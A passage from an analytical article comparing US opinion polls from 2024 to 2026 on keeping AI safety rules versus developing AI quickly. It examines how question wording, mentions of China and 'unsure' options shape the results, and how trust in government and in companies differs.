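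Much of the other publicity focused on national security rather than Americans' support for safety rules. On 17 September 2025, Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) led with the weapons question, while Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) led with the finding that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Three weeks later, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the country within 20 years. Neither that article nor Uchida's five takeaways for non-profits mentioned the 80%.

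The two partners also discussed the survey on their podcasts. The description of The Gallup Podcast's *The Promise and Peril of AI, Through Americans' Eyes* (2025) mentions safety and governance and links to the article on rules, but doesn't give the figure. In *Justin Lall and Rama Elluru on Public Opinion of AI*, an episode of SCSP's podcast NatSec Tech, Lall, of Gallup, and Elluru, of SCSP, discussed the economy, national security and daily life, according to the episode notes. The notes also link to an SCSP post whose URL contains the words "we commissioned a poll with Gallup". This suggests that SCSP paid for at least part of the 2025 survey, which Gallup's word "partnership" doesn't make clear.

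A legislator could fairly quote the 80% against a bill that repealed AI safety rules to speed up development, because Gallup offered respondents nearly that choice. The figure is less relevant to the dispute over pre-emption, the proposal that federal law should override the states' own AI laws. If Congress stopped states from enforcing their safety rules without replacing them, there would be fewer rules, which most respondents didn't want. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a national standard, both sides could claim to be maintaining rules, and Gallup didn't ask which level of government should do so. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, polled voters on pre-emption directly, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) ranks it as the least popular of the proposals tested.

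## What other polls found with different wording

Other pollsters have also asked Americans to choose between careful and fast AI development, and the share choosing care has ranged from 35% to 80%. Gallup's 80% for keeping safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly, is at the top of that range. Most of the polls found a clear majority for care, but the one whose question described losing the lead to China as a consequence of care did not.

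### Five other versions of the choice

The polling company Harris asked about companies rather than the government. It surveyed 2,123 adults for Axios in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted them to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. This wording probably raised support for the slower option, because few people like the idea of choosing mistakes. Axios' article doesn't explain how Harris recruited its respondents.

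Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, jointly direct the Fox News polls. They draw registered voters at random from a national voter file and interview most of them by telephone. From 12 to 15 December 2025, they asked 1,001 voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Fox News (2025) reports that 80% chose careful development to address risks and effects within the United States, and 19% chose rapid advancement to keep a lead over "China and other nations". In May 2026, the firms asked 1,002 voters about priorities for AI regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting public interests and 19% chose promoting innovation.

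Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, found much weaker support for putting oversight ahead of speed. The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 54% thought more government oversight was more important, "even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. The document doesn't describe how Bullfinch recruited people. Its margin of error, ±2.19 points, is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it doesn't account for weighting.

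Public First, a policy consultancy, asked about the same conflict in 2024 and found that more people favored speed. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, while 35% wanted it to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". The report calls its polls nationally representative but does not say how respondents were recruited or name a sponsor. Its foreword is by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants regulation that "fosters responsible innovation".

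| Poll | Careful option | Fast option | Careful / fast / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP-Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80 / 9 / 11 |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Companies get AI right, even if breakthroughs come later | Companies move quickly, even with mistakes | 77 / 23 / – |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | More government oversight, even if slower | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 54 / 23 / 23 |
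| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks at home | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80 / 19 / 1 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect public interests | Promote innovation | 80 / 19 / – |
| Public First, published May 2024 | Develop responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the frontier by developing rapidly | 35 / 43 / 22 |

All figures are percentages, and a dash means the published summary gives no figure for unsure respondents. The 22% for Public First is what remains after subtracting the percentages for the two answers from 100.

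### Why the answers differ

Part of the spread comes from how many people said they were unsure. Among respondents who chose a side, the share favoring the careful option was 90% for Gallup, 81% for Fox News in December, 77% for Harris, 70% for Demand Progress and 45% for Public First. Leaving out unsure respondents brings the Demand Progress result much closer to the Harris one, though it is still 20 points below Gallup's. This calculation assumes that unsure people would divide like everyone else if they had to choose, but they might not, since people with no firm view may be more easily swayed by the wording.

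The word "government" probably explains some of the remaining gap, although both polls used it. Gallup's careful answer named benefits to people, safety and data security, while the Demand Progress answer described only the government's power. Respondents who chose the Demand Progress answer were also supporting "more" oversight, while those who chose Gallup's were supporting keeping existing rules. In the same Demand Progress survey, 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. At least 22% of adults therefore wanted that requirement without choosing more government oversight, even though some public body would presumably have to enforce it.

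Mentioning China seems to have had little effect on the total. Fox News got the same 80% to 19% split with China in the question and without it. But the pattern by age changed. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour care in December. In May, only 66% of the under-30s put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the oldest group. The reversal makes sense if older voters care more about staying ahead of China, as they did in the 2025 SCSP-Gallup survey, and younger ones are more attracted by "innovation". The totals may therefore match only because these two wording effects cancelled out.

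Telling respondents that careful development could mean losing the lead appears to matter much more. A Fox News respondent could choose careful development and still expect the United States to stay ahead, but a Public First respondent had to accept that China might take the lead. Public First also gave no drawback for the fast option, whereas Gallup gave one for each answer. Both features of the Public First question made care harder to choose, so its result of 43% to 35% probably underestimates support for care when people consider the drawbacks of both options.

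Public First's poll is old, but the division it found persists. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many people evidently take both the danger of AI and the danger of falling behind seriously, and a question that mentions only one will make opinion look more settled than it is.

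The alternative a question offers can matter as much as the drawback it mentions. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels about banning local data centres. The same ban, identically worded, won 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety and security requirements. The survey also found 78% for mandatory safety standards against 8% for no regulation, but 65% for a required government review of the most capable models against 22% for a voluntary one. Gallup's option favouring fast development was also fairly extreme, and a milder alternative, such as voluntary standards, would probably have drawn more than 9%.

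None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording. Fox News polled registered voters while Gallup polled all adults, Public First asked a year before Gallup, and the pollsters recruited respondents differently. Only a split-sample experiment, which gives different wordings to random halves of one sample, could separate the effect of wording from these differences. With 1,500 people in each half and the design effect of the 2025 Bentley-Gallup wave, the margin of error for a gap between results near 80% would be about ±4.5 points. Such an experiment could detect a gap of 6.5 points, a quarter of the 26-point gap between Gallup and Demand Progress.

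### Support after hearing the arguments against

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested a common objection to results like these, that people support regulation because they haven't heard the case against it. Respondents read that case before they answered. The survey ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and included 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9%.

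Respondents first read a briefing on AI's benefits and harms, then considered a proposal to require new AI programs to pass tests before being used for decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and health care. The government or an independent body it had verified would run the tests. Respondents rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, presented alternately. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material.

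Each argument for testing convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, while each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Overall support was a little less firm than the 79% suggests, because only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10.

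Many respondents accepted points from both sides. The argument that cutting corners on safety is worse than slowing some innovation was convincing to 84%, and the argument that federal officials would gain too much power was convincing to 69%, so at least 53% found both convincing. Opt-in respondents' tendency to choose the positive end of a scale may explain some of this, but it would raise the ratings of both sides.

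The survey is good evidence that a majority still supports testing after hearing objections to it. Support was also higher among people with postgraduate degrees (93%) than among those with a high-school education or less (75%), which is hard to explain if support comes from ignorance. But the researchers didn't ask people for their views before showing them the arguments, so they can't tell whether the arguments raised or lowered support. The arguments in favour also had the advantage of concrete stories, such as a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the arguments against were mostly general.

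A bigger gap is that none of the five arguments against testing mentioned China. Dupont and colleagues found almost equal agreement with arguments for keeping the lead and for responsible development. When the Maryland researchers asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, they did include the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% still favoured working for a treaty, down from 81% in 2024. But a treaty would bind rivals too, so this doesn't show how people would respond to a rule that restrained only American companies.

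### Opinion of AI in 2026

Like the Bentley-Gallup survey, other polls in 2026 found that Americans had become more negative about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac's figures are well above the 39% in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup wave, probably because Quinnipiac didn't offer "equal amounts" as an answer.

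Opinion on the speed of development was more consistent. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. That poll ran from 24 to 28 September and used a randomly recruited panel. In February, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of its own panel, and 63% said "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, but the share saying "too quickly" was only one point lower than in the AP-NORC poll, so this opinion seems fairly firm.

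Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. This is close to Gallup's result, but Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose one policy, which makes agreement easier than asking them to choose between two. On a separate question about pace, which had four options, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down.

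### Wanting rules without trusting the government

Most Americans want AI rules, but most also doubt that the government can make them work. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on its February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

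Pew's result for companies is less negative than Bentley-Gallup's, which found that 73% had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI in May 2026. Pew offered five levels of confidence, with "some" in the middle, and a "not sure" option, which gave doubtful respondents two easier answers. Pew also didn't ask the question in 2025, so its flat figures can't show whether confidence rose and then fell between its polls, as trust did in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

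Distrust of the government depends partly on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, a period when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A Democrat who doubts that this administration will regulate AI well may still want strong rules. People who doubt that the government will regulate "effectively" also include both those who expect it to do too much and those who expect it to do too little, and the second group has good reason to want more regulation.

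People may also distrust the companies just as much. At least 26% of adults in Pew's survey lacked confidence in both the government and the companies, so they would be choosing between two groups they don't trust. When the AI Policy Institute offered only government-led or company-led safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies. In December 2025, Fox News asked whom people trusted most to regulate AI and listed the states (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%) separately. Together these drew 61%, although the tech industry was the most common single answer at 28%.

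In a survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, 55% of respondents trusted independent experts to ensure proper guardrails, compared with 50% for tech companies and 42% for federal agencies, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025). This preference may be one reason Quinnipiac's "independent" standards were so popular.

The Maryland survey is the most direct evidence that people hold both attitudes at once. In it, 69% of respondents found the warning about excessive federal power convincing and 79% favoured compulsory testing, so at least 48% did both.
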